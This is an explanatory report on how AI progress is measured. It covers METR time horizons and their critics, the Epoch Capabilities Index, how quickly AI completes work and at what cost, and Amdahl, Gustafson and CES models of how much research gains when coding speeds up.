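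These results measure performance at one level, so they do not show how fast it is growing. If models produce no useful evaluations this year, there is no doubling time to calculate yet, and they may improve quickly next year or hardly at all. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though at very different absolute levels. But agents performed substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

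### Has growth already begun to slow?

The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a plateau could be near without showing in the data so far. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. The S-curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

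This particular S-curve was wrong, because later models exceeded its ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point, and the leading models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes in mid-2025, so the fitted curve must level off somewhere between three and four hours. Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, was already above that, though its interval was wide enough to include lower values. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, and the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval is more than twice the ceiling.

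Part of the trouble was that Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, so the newest models, which had the longest horizons, largely determined its shape. Estimating GPT-2's two-second horizon as ten minutes would have added less to the total error than missing a three-hour horizon by 15 minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a twofold error the same weight at any length. On a scale of minutes, the gains from late 2024 to late 2025 look like a straight line, as does the middle of an S-curve.

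Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and "reasoning", each with its own S-curve. In reasoning, a model works through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before answering, as OpenAI's o1-preview did from September 2024. The estimated turning points are November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. By the second date, the percentage growth rate should have dropped well below its earlier level. METR's November figures show no such drop, although a few months is a short time to judge by.

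Ge and colleagues also proved that if several technologies follow identical S-curves that start at evenly spaced times, their product grows exponentially until the first one matures. The growth rate then falls by an equal step each time another matures, reaching zero when all have matured. With five technologies, growth starts at five times the rate of a single one, then slows to four times, then three. On a logarithmic chart, the line for their product can't get steeper. The actual line has become steeper since 2023, so at least one of the assumptions fails. Newer technologies may improve faster than older ones, or developers may keep finding more of them.

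Ge and colleagues write that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop, just as Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves depends on the next curve arriving. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. METR did not fit an S-curve because, with data from only the early part of the curve, tiny changes can produce very different ceilings. What happened to the June 2025 turning point illustrated this problem within months.

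### Is every doubling worth the same?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams, which estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then allowed a curved relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, where METR's formula requires a straight line.

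The average difficulty of tasks for AI rises fairly steadily with the time they take a person, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Models passed through the flat range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Their progress in those two years may have been less impressive than the chart suggests, and progress since then more impressive by comparison.

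Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Models' release dates aren't used to calculate their horizons, so the method itself doesn't create the trend. The two statisticians also plotted the ability scores from their own analysis, which aren't converted into hours. After rescaling, these scores almost matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability with unreliable hour labels on its vertical axis.

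The labels matter most for forecasts, because the relationship between human time and difficulty may not stay straight for tasks longer than the 228 in this analysis. If month-long tasks are hardly harder for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement will lengthen horizons sharply. Horizons could stall if month-long tasks are much harder, even while the models keep improving as before. In some fields the relationship is already weak. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

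### Horizons at higher reliability

People rarely hire someone who fails half the time. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, and they are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong (tdo, 2025), lists GPT-5's horizon as 25 minutes at 80% success and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. The invented system from earlier shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises, and how long its successors would take to reach the original horizon at the higher rate.

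| Required success rate | Horizon | Time until it reaches 128 minutes, doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 128 minutes | already there |
| 80% | 26 minutes | 10 months |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 1.8 years |
| 99% | 38 seconds | 2.7 years |

As long as the slope *b* stays the same, horizons at every level of reliability double at the same pace, though models reach a given horizon later under a stricter standard. METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher levels, but it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may have widened. In METR's early-2026 figures, Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about an hour and a 50% horizon of 12 hours or more, a ratio about twice GPT-5's. With so few long tasks, this could also be noise in the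 50% figure.

Which row matters depends on who checks the work. A comment on *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, contrasts a programmer, who can review each result and discard the failures, with a company that sends results straight to customers. A 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks is transformative for the programmer but disastrous for the company, since unattended commercial use requires something between 95% and 99.9%.

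Data from AI companies raise a more serious doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures on how AI performs in everyday work at OpenAI and Google, drawn from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a Google document. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and the extrapolated horizons may be too high. Still, the comparison is evidence that growth on tidy, self-contained tasks may overstate growth on ordinary work.

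### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, measures progress without reference to human time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, again using item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on a single scale. Easy benchmarks distinguish among weak models, and hard ones among strong models. Models tested on both connect the two, so the index can track progress for years even though each benchmark eventually becomes too easy.

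The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5's score is 15% higher, but it would be 67% higher if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, which would leave the ranking and the gaps unchanged. Percentage changes on this scale therefore have no meaning, and neither does exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage. Steady progress on the ECI means gaining the same number of points each year, which is a straight line on a graph.

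A straight line on Epoch's ECI doesn't contradict METR's exponential, because the ECI reports ability directly while METR converts it into hours. In METR's formula, a steady rise in the ability *a* produces exponential growth in the horizon. METR's chart is also a straight line when the vertical axis counts doublings.

An ECI score doesn't show what a model can do at work. Epoch recently gave six models real tasks from its own staff. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores.

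Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes the objection further. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or hitting a wall, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmark scores and horizons are related to capability, but the same increase in either may reflect more improvement in some parts of the range than in others. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is an example, and they could detect it only because they had a second scale to compare with the first.

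### Did progress speed up?

Whether the pace has changed is a separate question from whether growth is exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The simplest was a single straight line. Others had a break, bent upward gradually, or rose towards infinity at a fixed date.

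A more flexible curve can nearly always be made to fit past data, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked how well the curve predicted those of the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had become faster than a single line fitted to data since 2023 would imply. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

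On METR's logarithmic scale, two straight lines mean exponential growth followed by faster exponential growth. Epoch also tested curves in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, such as an exponential fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, which is a double exponential in hours. Several of these curves fit nearly as well as the two lines, so the data available in April 2026 couldn't establish whether progress had changed pace once or was still accelerating. The similar doubling time in METR's November update slightly favours a single change. However, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found this acceleration on Anthropic's internal version of the index, and that favours a further change.

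WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other work may not have accelerated in the same way, and METR's results on judgement also suggest this.

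### Which statements survive a change of scale

The same progress can be linear, exponential or S-shaped, depending on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the horizon of the invented system's successors doubles every 131 days, and someone tests each successor on tasks that take a person eight and a half hours.

| Days from the start | Ability *a* | Time horizon | Successes per failure | Success rate |
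|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 2.1 hours | 0.3 | 23% |
| 262 | 5.4 | 8.5 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 524 | 6.6 | 34 hours | 3.3 | 77% |
| 786 | 7.8 | 137 hours | 11 | 92% |
| 1,048 | 9.0 | 546 hours | 37 | 97% |

Ability rises in a straight line, the horizon and the odds grow exponentially, and the success rate follows an S-curve. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which introduces research that challenges this picture, describes METR's results in terms of the success rate, as surges from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. Someone who uses AI only for eight-hour tasks would see rapid gains and then hardly any, while METR's chart kept rising at the same rate.

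The claim that this year's models are better than last year's holds on every scale that ranks them in the same order. So do claims about dates, such as when a model first completed half of the eight-hour tasks, or how many months the 80% horizon lags behind the 50% one. Evidence of a sudden change of pace is also fairly robust to the choice of scale. Smoothly stretching or squeezing a scale multiplies the slope just before and just after the change by the same factor, so a sharp bend remains. Evidence of gradual acceleration is much less robust, because a different scale can create or remove it.

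Whether AI is "twice as capable as it was four months ago" depends entirely on the units. The evidence supports a narrower claim about self-contained, checkable software tasks, with length measured by how long they take humans. The length of the tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling every four to seven months. This growth mostly reflects progress on longer tasks that AI could not do before, whereas the everyday claim is about exponential improvement at tasks it has already mastered.

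## How fast does AI finish work?

AI finishes some tasks in a fraction of a second, but a research calculation or a large piece of software can take it minutes, hours or days. A person would often take far longer. The time depends mainly on how much of the work must be done in sequence and how long the AI waits for other programs and people.

### Tasks that take a fraction of a second

AI programs can finish in fractions of a second when they answer with a single forward pass, which is one run of the input through a neural network's fixed series of calculations. The image-recognition program in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2016) located and labelled the objects in 45 images a second, or about 22 milliseconds per image. Chess programs can be nearly as quick. In the fastest games on the Computer Chess Index, each program has 8 seconds for the whole game plus a little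 per move, so it typically moves in under half a second. It would play better with more time, so its speed depends partly on the time limit the tester chooses.

Some scientific predictions take longer than that but replace much slower methods. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, according to *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023). A conventional forecast can take hours on a supercomputer because it solves the equations of the atmosphere in steps of a few simulated minutes. Each forward pass of GraphCast advances the forecast six hours, so ten days takes 40 passes. GraphCast still starts from an estimate of the current weather, which meteorologists produce from observations by conventional methods.

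Determining a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of a protein with 256 amino acids in about 36 seconds, and one with 2,500 in about two hours, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). These times cover only the neural network. Before it runs, other software has to search databases for related proteins.

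### Why language models take longer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each forward pass through the model produces one token, which is added to the text before the next pass starts. A pass takes perhaps a hundredth of a second, but an answer of a thousand tokens needs a thousand passes, one after another, which would take about ten seconds.

Reasoning models need many more passes because they write out their reasoning at length before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, writing 50,000 tokens takes over eight minutes, even if the answer is a single number.

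Much of the time per token goes on moving data. For every pass, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, from its memory. Suppose a model uses 50 billion one-byte parameters per token and the chip reads 5 trillion bytes a second. Reading the parameters takes a hundredth of a second, so the model can't write more than 100 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators can split the model across several chips that read at the same time, but the chips then have to exchange results during every pass. Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, saving time when the guesses are right.

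Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how fast models write. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists the firm's figures for 87 models as of 7 June 2026, including these:

| Model | Tokens per second | Time to write 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 47 seconds |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
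| GPT-5 Codex | 195 | 4 minutes 16 seconds |

GPT-5 Codex ranked eleventh, so most models were slower than any of these. Mercury 2 is so fast because it drafts many tokens at once and then refines them, instead of writing them in strict order.

The fastest models are generally not the most capable. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* now gives the time per task in minutes. Among the models of November 2026, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra were the quickest, both at low reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at its two highest settings. An earlier version of the leaderboard ranked Celeris-1 and K2 Horizon first for tokens per second, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 first for capability.

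### Three minutes or a day: physics calculations

A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to finish if it writes a lot. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, ranging from fluid flow to black holes. The problems extend known results using known techniques, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The agents had web access and could run code. The table below shows their results, and its last column assumes that every model writes 100 tokens a second.

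| Model | Problems solved | Tokens written per problem | Writing time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 18,000 | 3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 143,000 | 24 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 115,000 | 19 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 460,000 | 77 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 194,000 | 32 minutes |

DeepSeek's model would have to write 25 times as fast as Astra to finish at the same time, and it solved little more than half as many problems. Astra's output varied widely around its average, with about 3,000 tokens for one problem (half a minute) and 59,000 for another (ten minutes). Astra cost an average of $2.33 a problem.

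Besides writing, the agents spent time searching the literature and running programs. One problem is about the patterns that form when a fluid flows over a flat plate, and solving it requires simulating the flow. On the same computer, a simulation takes as long for an AI as for a physicist. Chandra and colleagues limited most tasks to eight hours, and at least one DeepSeek run reached that limit.

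Checking the answers took people more time. The researchers initially marked several of Astra's answers as wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

### One fast worker or many copies

Serial speed is how fast a single chain of work runs when each step needs the result of the one before. Parallel capacity is how much work many copies can do at the same time. Fifty copies of an agent could work on all 50 physics problems at once and be done when the slowest copy finished. But they couldn't finish one long derivation in a fiftieth of the time, because line 20 depends on line 19.

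Copies can also try different approaches to the same problem, which helps when many approaches fail and a correct answer is easy to recognise. The wait is as long as the quickest successful attempt, however many copies run.

The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. These figures describe how much work AI can do at once, and an individual agent could be just as slow as before.

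### Eleven days to port Bun

Bun is a widely used set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many memory errors. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That would make Claude's translation more than 30 times faster in calendar time. However, nobody has done the work by hand to check the estimate, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

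The copies wrote 690 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, one copy would have taken 80 days to write that much, so finishing the port in 11 days required parallel work. But 64 copies writing constantly at that speed would have finished in about 30 hours, or two and a half days at half the speed. Most of the 11 days therefore went on something other than writing.

The copies wrote the first draft quickly. By 4 p.m. on 4 May, they had added more than 750,000 lines of code, though none of it worked yet. The compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, then found about 16,000 errors. Some parts of the code depended on each other in circles, and the copies had to untangle these before they could see the full list of errors. They could then divide up the errors and fix them in parallel.

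Working in parallel also caused delays. Early on, copies ran commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished changes, so Sumner stopped the run and banned those commands. A single slow search could also freeze the computer's disk for minutes. Giving every copy its own version of the project would have filled the disk, so the copies shared four versions.

From 8 May the main job was passing Bun's tests, which make over a million checks on each operating system. Some tests take more than a minute, and some deliberately push the computer to its limits. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. It took two days to get from 972 failing test files to 23, and another day and a half before everything passed on Linux. The final confirmation that the tests passed on every system came on 14 May.

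People limited the speed of other stages. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude before any new code was written, then most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process. After the new code went into the main project, the team completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. In July the Rust version was still only a preview, although Anthropic had been using it in one of its own products since June. Willison (2026) noted that Sumner had been promising a blog post about the rewrite for much longer than the rewrite took.

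Speed also reduced the amount of work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version and the new one has to catch up. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, so it had much less to catch up with.

### A longer job at OpenAI

Bun suited this approach unusually well because the old code specified exactly what the new code should do and the tests worked in either language. A job without those advantages can take much longer.

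OpenAI describes a new product that three engineers built with its Codex agent, starting from an empty repository. After five months it had about a million lines of code, added in roughly 1,500 batches of changes. That is about as much code as the Rust version of Bun, but the work took about 14 times as long. The model was older, which probably explains some of the difference. A new product also needs people to decide what it should do, and those decisions depend partly on seeing earlier versions work.

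### Cost is falling faster than speed is rising

The trend in cost is much clearer. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

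The 13-fold figure is an average. Once AI reaches a particular score, the cost of reaching that score keeps falling quickly, but by a smaller percentage each year. It falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down.

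Other estimates differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and cites earlier studies with factors from about 3 to 1,000, depending on the test and the level of performance. These are all large declines, but they are declines in price, which also depends on profit margins and on how much investors subsidise users.

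AI can become cheaper without becoming faster. An operator can lower the cost by handling many users' requests in the same forward pass, because the chip then reads the parameters once for all of them. This doesn't speed up any user's answer and may delay it.

Generation speed can't have risen as fast as cost has fallen. A 13-fold gain every year for five years would multiply speed by about 370,000. If a model now writes 100 tokens a second, its 2021 predecessor would have taken about an hour to write one token, but people were already using GPT-3 interactively that year.

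Speed may still be growing exponentially, but much more slowly. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 read about 2 trillion bytes a second from memory, and its B200 of 2024 read about 8 trillion, so memory speed doubled roughly every two years. If nothing else changed, a model of fixed size would double its writing speed about as often. The time needed to reach a fixed standard has probably fallen faster, since small, quick models now match scores that once required large ones. In chess, the comparison of Stockfish versions showed that the thinking time needed for a given strength halved every nine or ten months between 2021 and 2024. There is too little evidence to estimate a doubling time for language models.

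Users have also put much of the extra speed toward harder work. In 2021 a language model replied within seconds because it could do little more than write a short reply. By 2026 an engineer could usefully keep dozens of copies of a model running for 11 days. AI now does old tasks faster, but the hardest tasks it can complete take much longer than the hardest ones did five years ago.

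## How much does research gain when only part of it gets faster?

Research as a whole usually speeds up much less than the part that got faster. If AI did half of a project's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish at most twice as fast. Researchers can often do better by spending the time they save on whatever is now most worth doing. How much better depends on how far extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another, which is hard to measure.

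### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of which are spent on data analysis. If an AI system makes the analysis a thousand times faster, those 30 days shrink to about 43 minutes. The other 70 days don't change, so the project now takes slightly over 70 days and is about 1.43 times faster. Another thousandfold improvement in the analysis would save only about 43 more minutes.

To get the general formula, let *p* be the share of the original time that the accelerated work took, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up. If the whole project took 1 unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part takes *p*/*s*. The project therefore becomes

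1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*).

| Share of the work that gets faster | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 19.6 | 20 |

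Once a tool is fast, using it for more of the work helps more than making it faster. If a tool makes half the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.82. Making the tool another hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up to 2.00. Using the original tool for 80% of the work raises it to 3.57.

The formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl. He argued that using many processors at once would not by itself make computers much faster. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", such as moving data around, which had to happen in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Between 13% and 20% of the original work would then still have to run in sequence, so extra processors could never make the computer more than about five to seven times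 faster. The paper contains no equations, and others later turned its argument into the formula above.

When several parts of a job speed up by different amounts, the overall speed-up is 1/(*w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + …), where *w* is each part's share of the original time and *s* is its speed-up. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) points out that this is a weighted harmonic mean, an average that the slow parts pull down strongly. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding, a fifth reading and the rest on other things. If coding becomes eight times faster, the week's work goes 1.78 times faster. Doubling the reading speed as well raises that to 2.16, which is more than the researcher would gain from unlimited coding speed alone.

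The same arithmetic applies to designing computer chips. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) assumes, for illustration, that writing or editing the design takes 20% of the time. An AI system that does this 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast one would make it 1.25 times faster. The paper notes that agents may also speed up specifying, debugging and checking the design, which would raise the share of the work that gets faster. It also notes that real work doesn't happen strictly in sequence. If a researcher reads papers while a simulation runs, and the reading takes longer, a faster simulation saves no time.

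### Choosing the right numbers for the formula

The share *p* and the speed-up *s* have to describe the same work, which is easy to get wrong. METR discusses Tamkin and McCrory's (2025) estimate of how much the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. Together, these figures imply a productivity gain of around 17%.

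But the 11% covers whole categories of work, while the fivefold speed-up comes from particular requests that people chose to give Claude. One category is translating written material, including legal documents and scientific works. A typical request might be to translate one paragraph into French. Claude may make that five times faster without speeding up a professional translator's whole job as much. People also tend to use AI where it helps most. For these reasons, METR thinks the estimate is probably too high.

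The share of work that stays slow can also change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code. Staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than they had time to pursue. Anthropic has since given part of the reviewing to Claude, which checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it joins the shared code. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The ceiling in Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division of work between people and machines, so it rises whenever machines take over more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

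### When people take on more work instead

Amdahl's law assumes that people want the same work done sooner. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that hardly anyone uses a faster computer that way. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to be done in sequence, which by Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up to roughly 110 to 200 times, but the researchers reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

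They did this by making the problems bigger. With twice as many processors, they simulated twice as much detail, while the sequential work, such as loading the program, took about as long as before. Gustafson therefore kept the running time fixed and asked how long a single processor would have needed for the larger problem. If *q* is the share of the *new* running time spent on the accelerated part, the speed-up is (1 − *q*) + *qs*, which grows without limit as *s* increases.

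If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding and coding becomes four times faster, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.6 for the old list of tasks. Gustafson's formula gives a speed-up of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 for the new list. The gain in value normally lies between the two.

Gustafson's figure is a good measure when people badly wanted the extra work, such as a more detailed simulation, but it can be very misleading when they didn't. Suppose a researcher spends two hours of the week getting AI to build small apps that would have taken 400 hours by hand, and spends the other 38 hours as before. The week's work would have taken 438 hours without AI, so the apparent speed-up is about 11-fold, though the research has hardly changed. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that this kind of measure can overstate the gain in value by any factor, however large. One of them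 began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. He had built almost none before, which is evidence that they weren't worth much to him.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both formulas to people who manage AI agents. In its model, agents do the routine parts of a job, and a person makes the decisions that the novel parts require, one at a time. Adding agents doesn't shorten a task that is mostly novel, but it lets the person take on more routine work in the same time. If the model is right, a laboratory could run many more familiar kinds of experiments without finding its next original idea much sooner. This result depends on the assumption that agents can't handle novelty, so it would weaken if they learned to.

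### Three ways to combine coding with everything else

Economists use a production function to find where the gain in value lies between the two figures. This is a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. The output here is research, and the inputs are code (*C*) and everything else (*N*), such as reading, planning and writing. Both inputs equal 1 before AI arrives, and coding takes a share *p* of the working week.

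If code (*C*) and other work (*N*) are **perfect complements**, every unit of research needs them in a fixed proportion, as a pair of shoes needs one left and one right. Research output is the smaller of *C* and *N*, so extra code is useless without more of everything else. When coding gets faster, the researcher does best to spend less time on it until the two match again. The uplift then equals the one in Amdahl's law.

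With a **Cobb-Douglas** function, research output is *C*^*p* × *N*^(1−*p*). More code always helps, but each additional unit helps less than the last. The best division of time stays the same however fast coding becomes, because coding gets easier but additional code becomes less valuable, and the two effects cancel out. The uplift is *s*^*p*.

**Constant elasticity of substitution (CES).** This general form includes the other two as special cases. Research output is

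[*p* *C*^*ρ* + (1 − *p*) *N*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*e* − 1)/*e*,

where *e* is the elasticity of substitution. If the time needed for a unit of code falls by 1% relative to other work, a researcher who divides the week as well as possible will produce about *e*% more code relative to everything else. An elasticity of 0 gives perfect complements and an elasticity of 1 gives Cobb-Douglas. (At exactly 1 the general formula breaks down, but it approaches the Cobb-Douglas result from either side.) Above 1, code and other work are substitutes, like butter and margarine. The researcher uplift is

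*R* = [*p* *s*^(*e*−1) + (1 − *p*)]^(1/(*e*−1)).

The table applies this to the 40-hour week with coding four times faster.

| Elasticity *e* | Hours spent coding | Code produced | Everything else produced | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 8 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 2.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 20 | 4 times | same as before | 2.0 |
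| 2 | 32 | 6.4 times | 0.4 times | 2.5 |

The researcher uses AI mainly to spend less time coding if the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research tasks is low. A high elasticity means code can largely replace those tasks, so the researcher writes code nearly all week and neglects them.

At a fourfold speed-up, the uplift ranges from 1.6 to 2.5 depending on the elasticity, but the choice of elasticity matters much more when coding becomes extremely fast. If the elasticity is below 1, the uplift has a ceiling of (1/(1 − *p*))^(1/(1−*e*)). When coding was half the job, the ceiling is 2 for perfect complements and 4 for an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Under Cobb-Douglas, with the same half share, a millionfold coding speed-up would make the researcher a thousand times more productive, even though reading, planning and writing took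 as long as before. That is hard to believe, so Cobb-Douglas is safer for moderate speed-ups than for extreme ones.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic starts from the amount of finished code that contributors add to the company's shared codebase each day, which has risen eightfold since 2021–2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

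Kwa assumed that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, which was about the middle of the answers people gave him. He also assumed that AI sped up only coding. Under Cobb-Douglas, research output then grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of time spent coding, which Kwa considers very uncertain. If coding took up 30% of the job, the uplift would be 8^0.3, or 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3. It would exceed 2 only if coding took up more than a third of the job.

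Assuming that AI helps only with code, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If AI makes the rest of the job even 1.3 times faster, Kwa's figure rises to 3.22. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model than they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The Cobb-Douglas model would give a similar figure if everything besides coding had become twice as fast. Another possible explanation is that employees overestimated their gains, and Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

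### Why the elasticity barely changes the result

Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, but its value makes very little difference to how much research gains from an eightfold rise in code output.

The reason is that Anthropic reported how much code people produced, and not how much faster each hour of coding became. Output also depends on how many hours they spend coding. In the CES model, the two are linked by

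code output = *s*^*e* × *R*^(1−*e*),

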